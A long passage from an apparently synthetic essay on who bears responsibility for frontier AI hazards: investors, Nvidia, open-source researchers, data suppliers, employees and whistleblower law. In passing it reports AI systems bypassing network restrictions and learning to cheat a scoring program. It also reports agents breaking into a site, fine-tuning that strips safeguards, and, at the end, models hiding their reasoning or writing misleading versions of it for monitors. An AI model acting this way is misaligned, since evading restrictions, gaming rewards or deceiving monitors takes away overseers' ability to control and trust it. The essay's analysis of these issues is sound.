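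Shareholders can reasonably be expected to use whatever influence their shares give them, but making every one of them investigate Claude would be pointless. Those with votes can ask for better safety reporting and support directors who take it seriously. In a model by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, voting leads companies to the socially best result if most investors care even slightly about harm to others. Selling shares does so only if everyone cares a great deal, because less concerned investors buy them. The finding on voting assumes that shareholders have effective votes and know what they are voting on, and neither is certain at a frontier developer.

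Many people will own such shares without choosing to, much as writers whose books were crawled never agreed to help train a model. Someone whose pension fund buys every large company may never have heard of the prospectus. The fund's managers know what they own and usually cast the votes, so they are better placed to ask questions and have less excuse for not reading the 93 pages of warnings.

### Nvidia as supplier, owner and guarantor

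The tests become harder to apply when one company fills several roles. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia owned $99 billion of shares and similar stakes in other companies by late July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Kress said the company had put nearly $50 billion into frontier laboratories, including a $30 billion commitment to OpenAI in February. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

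Nvidia also supports the companies that rent out its chips. Its commitments to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, exceed $170 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Some of this support is guaranteed minimum revenue, as Network World's *Nvidia's next move?* explains. Nvidia promises to buy computing capacity from a neocloud in certain circumstances, which makes it safer to build a data centre before finding customers. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) describes a further plan for Wall Street to underwrite data-centre debt that Nvidia would partly back.

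The largest of these arrangements was for a proposed OpenAI campus in Ohio. OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). In mid-August 2026, the companies were discussing a guarantee of just under $120 billion and a separate agreement to finance up to $350 billion of chip purchases. Two days later, The Information's *Nvidia $100B OpenAI Credit Support* (2026) put Nvidia's backing at $100 billion.

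Nvidia would do worse on three of the four tests as a guarantor than as a seller of chips. A guarantee for OpenAI's campus is specific to one developer. A firm that risks $100 billion on a customer also has strong reason to study that customer's business, including whether an accident or a new law might ruin it. And a guarantor wants the project to succeed. Nvidia may not care which model OpenAI builds next, but it clearly wants OpenAI to keep building models. Kress has called the investments a flywheel, meaning that they help create demand for more chips.

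Nvidia is also harder to replace as a guarantor than as a chip supplier. Another chip maker might supply some of the same computing, but few companies could persuade lenders to finance such a project. If the guarantee made the campus possible, Nvidia would have enabled whatever OpenAI trained there both by providing the chips and by making it possible to pay for them.

None of these reported terms gives Nvidia any control over what OpenAI's models can do or which safeguards they have. On this evidence, Nvidia is a very important contributor to OpenAI's models but not their creator. A company with this much leverage might still influence those decisions informally, and evidence that Nvidia had shaped a model or its release would change that conclusion.

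Nvidia should nevertheless owe more than the walker does, because of its combined roles. Before guaranteeing a developer's debts, it could reasonably ask to see how the developer tests its models, and it could say publicly if the developer refused. Its executives should also mention the company's financial interests when they reassure people about AI. When Huang called the level of concern unwarranted, he was speaking for a company that would lose money as a supplier, owner and guarantor if governments slowed AI down.

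The stakes also make his promise to cut off an unsafe customer less believable. If Nvidia stopped supplying OpenAI, it would lose the sales. If OpenAI's value then fell by half, a $30 billion stake would lose $15 billion. A failed data-centre project could also leave Nvidia owing money to the lenders. As Nvidia gets closer to a developer, it is likely to know more about a danger, but acting on it will also cost the company more.

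Nvidia's shareholders have shown that outside pressure can work quickly. Nvidia's shares fell 5% in late July after the first reports about the Ohio guarantee put it at $250 billion. Within three weeks the company had cut the proposal by more than half to address investors' concerns, Dina reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Those investors were worried about Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI's debts rather than the risks OpenAI's models pose to the public.

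## Open-source researchers and suppliers of training data

Nvidia can refuse future orders for its chips, but a researcher can't take back a method published years ago, and most people whose writing ends up in training data never decided to supply it. Many of these contributors earn nothing from the models they help to create, but those who release a complete model for free may be as responsible for a hazard as any company that charges for one.

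### Four acts called open source

People use "open source" for at least four acts. A researcher can publish a method, such as a new design for a neural network. A programmer can maintain a general software library that others use to train or run models. A developer can release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Someone else can then download those weights and modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

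| Act | Control over design | Specificity | Knowledge | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | None over later models | General | What researchers could foresee at the time | Rare |
| Maintaining a library | Over the library only | General | Usually general | Rare |
| Releasing weights | Full, if the releaser trained the model | Complete | Often detailed test results | Yes |
| Modifying a released model | Over the changes | Complete | Depends on what the modifier tests | Yes, for the modified version |

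Publishing a method and maintaining a library are much like Ash's catalogue sales. Releasing and modifying models are closer to what D does.

### A translation system with unexpected uses

The transformer is the best example of a large causal contribution made with little foresight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it mainly as a better way to translate. Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made the work hard to divide among processors. The transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so it trains much faster.

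Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French, and on analysing English grammar. Their largest translation model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁶ calculations, is more than four million times as high. The researchers released their code and hoped to extend the method to images, audio and video, but they didn't discuss risks or misuse.

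Most large language models now use some version of this design, but its inventors score poorly on all four tests for counting as creators of frontier hazards. They had no say in what later developers trained, they made the method for anyone to use, and they weren't part of any plan to build Claude or Gemini.

If supplying an indispensable idea were enough to make someone a creator, it would also be hard to decide which earlier researchers to leave out. The transformer relied on attention, an earlier technique that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had applied to translation in 2014. It would be odd to call Bengio, who now leads an international report on the risks of AI, a creator of every model the report covers.

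Someone who helped invent a method can later become a creator of a hazard through other work. Noam Shazeer and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He later co-founded Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued. Any responsibility he has for the company's app comes from his part in building it, and would be the same if someone else had invented the transformer.

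### What scientists should foresee

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence. A reckless person sees an unreasonable risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one fails to see a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Douglas doesn't think the value of knowledge exempts scientists from this duty. She argues that if they refuse to consider the consequences of their work, someone else will have to, and they will lose some of their freedom.

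John Forge reaches a similar conclusion in *The Responsible Scientist* (2008). He argues that scientists are responsible for outcomes they foresaw or should have foreseen, as well as those they intended.

What a scientist should foresee can change quickly. Most physicists who studied the neutron in the early 1930s had little reason to expect a bomb. That changed after chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep further results secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and in April 1939 published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. By then, the possible military use was plain to anyone in the field.

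Vaswani and colleagues were more like the early neutron researchers. They might have foreseen that better language software would make spam more convincing, but they had little reason to think about biological weapons while working on a translation system that used eight chips. Someone who discovers a much cheaper way to train frontier models in 2026 has no such excuse, because developers themselves have described the dangers. She should consider who would benefit before publishing. She is responsible for her decision to publish, but foreseeing the dangers doesn't give her control over the models that others train, so her responsibility is narrower than a creator's.

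A defender of open science could reply that a researcher who publishes a powerful method discloses it to everyone at once, whereas a firm that keeps one secret leaves the public unable to examine it. Joliot-Curie's result partly supports this. It prompted physicists in Britain to warn their government about a possible bomb, but it also prompted physicists in Germany to write to theirs, presenting the bomb as an opportunity.

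Researchers can publish how a method works without explaining how it could harm people. A reader could have understood every equation in the transformer paper without learning of any danger. Publication therefore meets a duty to disclose only if it explains the hazard in terms that the people exposed to it can understand. A creator would also have to keep the warning current, and few researchers return to old papers to do that. Still, adding a paragraph about foreseeable misuse to a paper on a new method would take little effort and seems reasonable to expect.

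### Maintaining a general library

Programmers who write widely used AI software often make the same defence as Nvidia. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) describes interviews in which developers near the start of the supply chain considered their work too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny. Those nearer the end felt unable to fix the problems they had inherited, so if both groups are sincere, nobody deals with those problems.

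The maintainers are mostly right that they don't create frontier hazards. A library that multiplies large tables of numbers is as useful to a weather service as to D. But a maintainer controls the library and can change it after release more easily than a researcher can change a published method. If a bug would let thieves copy D's weights, the maintainer created that weakness and should warn users about it. How much an unpaid volunteer should be expected to investigate is a separate question, and European liability law largely exempts such volunteers from paying compensation.

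A tool's purpose can also be narrower than its maintainer admits. Widder and Wong discuss research on deepfake software, where the harm came from how freely people distributed it rather than from a flaw in its design. Someone who maintains a tool for stripping safeguards from released models can't plausibly claim that it is as general-purpose as a library for multiplying numbers.

Some open-source projects use licences that forbid harmful uses, which gives maintainers a little control over how others use their software. A licence is much more likely to deter a company that fears lawsuits than an anonymous criminal. It also usually governs how people use the software and doesn't let the maintainer decide how a developer designs a model.

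### Releasing frontier weights

A developer that trains a frontier model is already its creator before releasing anything. Publishing the weights increases the hazard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone can alter a model whose weights are public, and that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo most existing safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer gives up the ability it had while the weights were private to watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails.

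Releasing a model's weights is one of the most important decisions anyone makes about how safe it will be. The developer remains responsible for having made the model so easy to alter, even if another person's free and informed choice to remove the safeguards might excuse it from responsibility for that person's crime. The developer also loses control over what people do with the model, but it gives up that control voluntarily, so the loss doesn't reduce its obligations.

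Defenders of open weights also argue that releasing a model lets outside researchers study it and keeps a few companies from having too much power. These are serious reasons to release some models, but they don't change who made the model. Outside researchers may discover dangers that the developer missed, but the developer can't assume they will do its investigating.

A developer can't keep a warning up to date for thousands of altered copies it has never seen, so its duty should cover only the model it released and the changes it could expect people to make. Before release, it should test versions without the safeguards, since somebody will soon produce one. Afterwards, it should publish warnings about any new dangers where people who download the model are likely to see them. With that limit, it is fair to call a developer that releases frontier weights a full creator of the model's hazards.

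Someone can also release a model without having trained it. If a thief posts D's private weights online, D still made the model, but the thief is a creator of the additional danger, because posting the weights removed every protection that depended on keeping them private. The operator of the website that hosts the file is more like a cloud provider, since it made no decisions about the model but can take the file down once it learns what the file contains.

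### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. When a developer uploads a model to someone else's website, the developer rather than the website is the provider, according to European Commission (2025) guidelines.

The guidelines also treat a person who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale danger that the most capable models pose. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

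If D trained its model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁴ calculations is far below it, while one that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider. Reaching the threshold would take about 58 days on 10,000 chips if each could do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and used 40% of that capacity.

A modifier that cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

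The Commission's reasoning resembles the tests of control and knowledge. It thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier, who made the change, should examine it. As a new provider, the modifier normally has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk.

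Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is. The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, on models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on 550 billion. That is about 1/1,800 of the original training and 1/600 of the threshold, and removing ordinary safeguards usually takes much less training. A company could also exceed the threshold with a harmless change, such as improving a model's Portuguese.

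Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that use AI, make the same criticism in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025). They note that the threshold is only indicative, so a modification below it might still make someone a provider if it changed the model's risk enough. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold for now and says it may revise its approach.

The effort it takes to remove a safeguard shouldn't matter morally. Someone who deliberately removes one in an afternoon has still decided how safe that version of the model will be. That person is a creator of the added danger and should at least not distribute the altered model as though it were the original.

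### Where the open-source exemptions stop

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to businesses that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information about its use, and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

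One reason for the exemptions is that publishing so much already makes a model transparent, which is a legal version of the argument that publication is disclosure. But weights reveal little about training data, so the Act still requires open-source providers to publish a summary of that data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

All three exemptions end if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

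### Four kinds of data supplier

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses "data providers" for both platforms that collect their users' posts and firms that assemble or label large datasets. It notes that ownership of users' posts is increasingly contested. Separating the companies that sell data from the people who produced it helps when judging responsibility.

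**People whose work a developer took without consent** fail all four tests. Someone who explained bicycle repair on a forum, for example, didn't shape the model, write for it, know about it or want it. If anything, the developer owes that person an explanation. A forum owner that sold the posts is more answerable than all its users together, even if it wrote none of them, because it signed a contract and knew the buyer.

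**Dataset compilers** decide what to include, which gives them some control over what a model can learn. Most compile for general use, and no one compiling a vast web archive can read all of it. But some collections are dangerous because they are selective. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld, as a precaution, the collection of text their filter removed. The same documents are scattered thinly through ordinary datasets, but someone who gathered them into one file and published it would have made something new and would know why it was dangerous.

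**Annotation workers** label examples, compare a model's answers or screen out disturbing material. Their work is often specific to one model, but they follow someone else's instructions and may not know which model it is for. In 2023, critics complained that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic content for ChatGPT. Widder and Wong report that OpenAI replied in part that a subcontractor had managed the workers' pay and mental health care. Such workers have little power over the model and may have few other job options. A worker who sees a model give an alarming answer should report it if possible, but the public can't reasonably expect her to lose her income over it.

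**Experts paid to write training material in sensitive fields** come closest to being creators. D might hire a virologist to write examples about dangerous pathogens. If she only writes answers to D's specification, she resembles Lepora and Goodin's scientist who does a technical job for pay. She still knows far more than most contributors about what could go wrong, so she should ask what the examples are for. If she also helps decide which questions the model should refuse, she is designing part of its safeguards. She is then a creator in that respect, even if she took the job to make the model safer. She should speak up if she learns that the refusals don't work.

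### Why volume matters less than consent and knowledge

Suppose D's training data contains 10 trillion tokens. A newspaper archive that D crawled without permission accounts for 5 billion, or 0.05%. The virologist's 200 examples, at 1,000 tokens each, account for 0.000002%. The archive contains 25,000 times as much text as the examples, but it would be absurd to make the newspaper's duty to the public 25,000 times as demanding as the virologist's.

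Like the author of the crawled book, the newspaper didn't choose to contribute, so it scores zero on Lepora and Goodin's formula however much text it supplied. If it had licensed its archive to D, it would have chosen to contribute, but it would still know little about pathogens. A supplier that consents is answerable for taking part, but it has nothing useful to disclose unless it also has relevant knowledge.

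Knowledge without consent can also matter, though less. A scientist may realise that a crawler has collected her published papers and that some of them are sensitive. She isn't a creator of the model, and she probably can't remove her papers from it. If she discovers that the model explains her work in a dangerous way, she should tell the developer, just as the walker should report the rotten footbridge.

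### Filtering out dangerous text

The volume of text is also a poor guide to causal contribution, because some text matters much more than the rest. *Deep Ignorance* provides unusually direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on all the available text and others on text from which they had first removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats.

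The researchers' strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The researchers then tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did about as well as guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced scores less than some safeguards added after training did. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

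About a twelfth of the documents supplied most of one kind of knowledge and had no measurable effect on other kinds. The true share is probably lower. When O'Brien and colleagues used a second, more careful check in the final stage, the share they removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%, which suggests that many of the documents the first check flagged were harmless.

Several documents often contain the same fact, so removing one might change nothing. The result therefore doesn't make each author of a removed document an important cause. Together, the removed documents made a large difference, but their authors had never acted together.

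The models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were far smaller than frontier models, and the test questions measured knowledge of related facts, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use relevant information when a user supplied it with the question. Filtering also seems to work better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It might therefore do little to prevent Opus 5's occasional attempts to get around network restrictions, which may not have come from any particular set of documents.

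Later experiments support the main finding. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model was so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were discarded, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

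*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) also found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, but that someone who had the removed data could reverse the effect with few resources. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that discourages a model from learning a subject, to make the effect last longer. It again used medicine as a substitute for hazardous subjects, in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so nobody yet knows how well this works for real hazards in frontier models.

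### Who has the power to filter

A writer can request that crawlers skip her website, but other people may have copied or repeated what she wrote. A web archive could delete everything about viruses, but that would considerably hinder the vaccine researchers and historians who use it, and D might still find the same text elsewhere. Only D can see and change the whole mixture of data its model trains on.

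Filtering can take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues' full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation that training did, and ran in about a day and a half on 80 chips. A well-funded dataset compiler could also afford to do this, and should consider offering a filtered version because small developers may simply train on whatever it publishes.

Some suppliers do have power because nobody else has what they sell. A laboratory that holds the only copy of sensitive experimental data can decide by itself whether D's model learns from that data. The laboratory should find out why D wants the data, and its duty should cover the decision to supply it, though it doesn't decide what else D trains on.

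Developers already filter training data themselves. In November 2026, the developer of a model called Beam reported that it had removed duplicated text, sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training data, and that it planned more tailored filtering for particular harms (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

A developer that filters its training data also decides which dangerous material to leave in, and outsiders can rarely tell what that is. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked.

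## Engineers and researchers inside the developing firm

The employees who built a developer's data filter usually know what it removed. Other employees test the model, and executives read the results. If the developer owes the public a candid account of the hazard, these people will have to produce it. Whether they share the duty, or only the firm has it, depends partly on what a firm is.

### The firm's duty and its members' duties

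The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent in its own right because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that determine which choices count as the company's. If D's rules require the board to approve each release, a board vote is D's decision, but an engineer's choice to post the weights online on a whim is not. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a similar view in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and controls which option it takes. A frontier developer meets these conditions about as well as any company does.

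This view suits a duty that continues after individual employees leave. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that D's model could help a novice make a weapon, and then resigns. If a new test in June shows that the danger is worse, D still has to update its warning.

Manuel Velasquez argued in a 1983 reply to French that companies are not morally responsible for anything, because people intend and carry out everything a company does. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept that D can't run a test or write a warning unless a person does it. List and Pettit also think that members who carry out a group's decisions must answer for their own part. Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), argues that when a group has a duty, its members have duties to use their roles to help it fulfill that duty.

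The firm's members therefore share its duty according to their jobs. Evaluators investigate, executives approve the warning, and somebody has to keep it current. But while D can pay for a warning out of its revenue, an employee who gives one against D's wishes may lose her job. This is a good reason to demand less of her than of D, even if she knows everything D knows.

### Four jobs inside one firm

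The four tests give quite different results for different employees.

| | Control over design | Specificity | Knowledge | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who approves release | Final say on release and safeguards | Decides about this model | Reads summaries and can ask for more | Yes |
| Lead researcher who designs training | Decides much of what the model will be able to do | Works on this model | Knows the methods well, the test results perhaps less well | Usually |
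| Safety evaluator | Little, unless a bad result can stop the release | Tests this model | Often the most detailed | May mainly want the model to be safe |
| Junior engineer | Only over her own part | May write code for many models | What her team sees | May only want a salary |

The executive and the lead researcher are creators of the hazard, along with the firm. The executive can't excuse herself by saying that nobody showed her the bad results, because asking for them is part of approving a release. The researcher is a creator even if she has no vote on release, since she chose what the model would learn and how.

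The evaluator didn't build the model, but her job is to look for hazards, so she can't limit her duty by not looking. If D lets her block a release or choose safeguards, she shares control over how the model is made safe and becomes a creator in that respect. Without such authority, she may be less able than anyone else at D to reduce the danger, despite knowing more about it.

Control over a model's design doesn't always follow seniority, and it varies more among junior engineers. One might write a program that loads data onto chips faster, which doesn't determine how the model behaves. Another might write the program that scores the model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. If the model can score well by cheating, it may learn to cheat. The second engineer has made a small design decision, so she is a creator of that flaw, though not of the whole model, and should report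 it if she discovers it.

All four could console themselves, as Hinton did, with the thought that somebody else would have done the work. That is no better an excuse for staying silent inside a firm than outside one.

### Interviews with 27 engineers

Engineers themselves often draw the limits of their responsibility more narrowly. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from earlier participants. The group included four university researchers, seven open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals. They worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one identified as men.

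Participants in Widder and Nafus's study consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but engineers can also learn from it to treat the effects of their work as part of another module.

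One engineer who had built a demonstration of machine translation from open-source components didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because others had built it. He also didn't think he needed to correct biased translations, because the client who deployed the finished service would have final responsibility. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

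Companies organised work in ways that reinforced these attitudes. One engineer had no time in his week for ethical questions because nobody above him had asked him to consider them. Some teams had contractors fill in ethics assessments. At one company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns without involving an engineer who worked on them, although he agreed with the decision.

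Participants could see harms more clearly when they stopped thinking as engineers. One found it hard to answer friends who asked whether his work helped drones kill people. Some also acted on their concerns. A client wanted one team to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer on the team noticed from the videos that the workers' day ran from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of a face-detection tool that would have made it easy to identify individuals.

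Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward:

- Companies could keep modular work but say clearly who must consider which harms. Documentation would travel with the software, and each team would add what it knew.
- They could strengthen the connections between modules. Customers would routinely question suppliers, contracts would require answers, and engineers would hear about incidents elsewhere.
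- They could reject modularity and build each system slowly with the people it will affect. In one example, a team spent more than a year in regular meetings with community health workers to make a patient intake form.

The study is small, and its interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show how common these attitudes are at frontier developers. The engineers also had a better excuse than D's staff would have. The translation engineer didn't know who would use his work, whereas an engineer at D can probably ask a colleague what the safety tests found, unless D restricts access to the results for security.

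The first two proposals would suit D much better than the third, because nobody can identify in advance everyone a general-purpose model will affect. D could, for example, let evaluators add their disagreements to the document that management reads before approving a release. The engineer who wrote the scoring program could note there that she had never tested whether a model could cheat it.

### Telling the firm, officials or the public

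An employee who discovers a danger should normally start inside the firm, where somebody may be able to fix it quickly. If the firm does nothing, she can go to a regulator. Telling the public is usually the last step, particularly for details that would help someone make a weapon or steal a model. But she may reasonably voice general concerns publicly much earlier, since that needn't reveal secrets.

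Confidentiality terms and company shares affect each step differently. A contract seldom stops an employee from telling her manager about a danger, although it may stop her from discussing it with another team. Her shares can still discourage her, because developers often pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and she could lose those she hasn't yet earned if her objections get her fired. She risks the same loss by going to a regulator, even where the law overrides her confidentiality agreement. If she gives test results to a journalist, she may also face a lawsuit, and her warning may reduce the value of the shares she already owns. At a listed company, she generally can't avoid that loss by selling first, because trading on important undisclosed information is illegal.

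These pressures became public in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protections. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, although many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

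Some employees have since spoken openly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two people who still worked there publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. The statements Nolan quoted were opinions and general facts, which are harder for a company to call confidential than a test result.

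OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and colleagues may not be able to either. That uncertainty could make colleagues more cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

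### What whistleblower law protects

Employees have very different protections depending on where they work and what they report.

| Law | Whom it protects | Which dangers qualify | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | All employees who report a breach of law. Only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Not contractors | Breaches of law, or a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
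| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The firm, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| US federal law | No general protection for private-sector AI staff | Particular kinds of wrongdoing | Depends on the statute |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. D's evaluator clearly qualifies. The lead researcher and the junior engineer might not, although a broad reading could include many people, such as anyone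 who helps protect the model from theft.

The danger must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The harm must come from a single incident. An employee who expected an incident to kill 49 people and injure nobody else would fall below the threshold, although she is unlikely to be able to predict the toll so precisely. An employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face might not have qualified either, unless she had reason to expect enough damage to meet the threshold.

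Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, which is probably more useful. If D makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks, the junior engineer can report it to the attorney general even if she isn't a covered employee. D can't use a contract to stop such a report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But this doesn't permit her to send the evidence to a newspaper.

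Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the firm. They must update the employee every month and tell the firm's directors about such reports every quarter, which makes it harder for the directors to say they never knew. If an employee sues over retaliation, the law can shift the burden to the firm to justify its action, which could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. The state's fine for retaliation, by contrast, is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for these companies.

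Excluding contractors is a serious weakness. A California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the late changes to the bill. Developers often hire outside people to test for dangers, so an evaluator employed by D and a contractor working alongside them could see the same result but have quite different protection.

The European Union protects more kinds of worker. Koivula and Koch explain that its whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff, and sometimes allows public reporting when the matter is urgent or the worker risks retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can also write anonymously to the EU's AI Office, in any EU language. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches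 AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A danger that breaks no EU law may not qualify, but a developer that fails to assess its model's systemic risks may be breaking the AI Act. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco.

American federal law has no equivalent. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that other laws protect private workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee might therefore have federal protection if she reported that the company had deceived investors about a test, but not if she reported that it had released a dangerous model after telling them the truth.

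Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with similar protections that also covered contractors.

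All these laws give employees a right to report, not a duty. The advocates Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that SB 53 makes developers legally responsible for reporting but leaves a much greater moral responsibility with their staff.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers' strongest internal models can be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted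 the companies to stop training new models.

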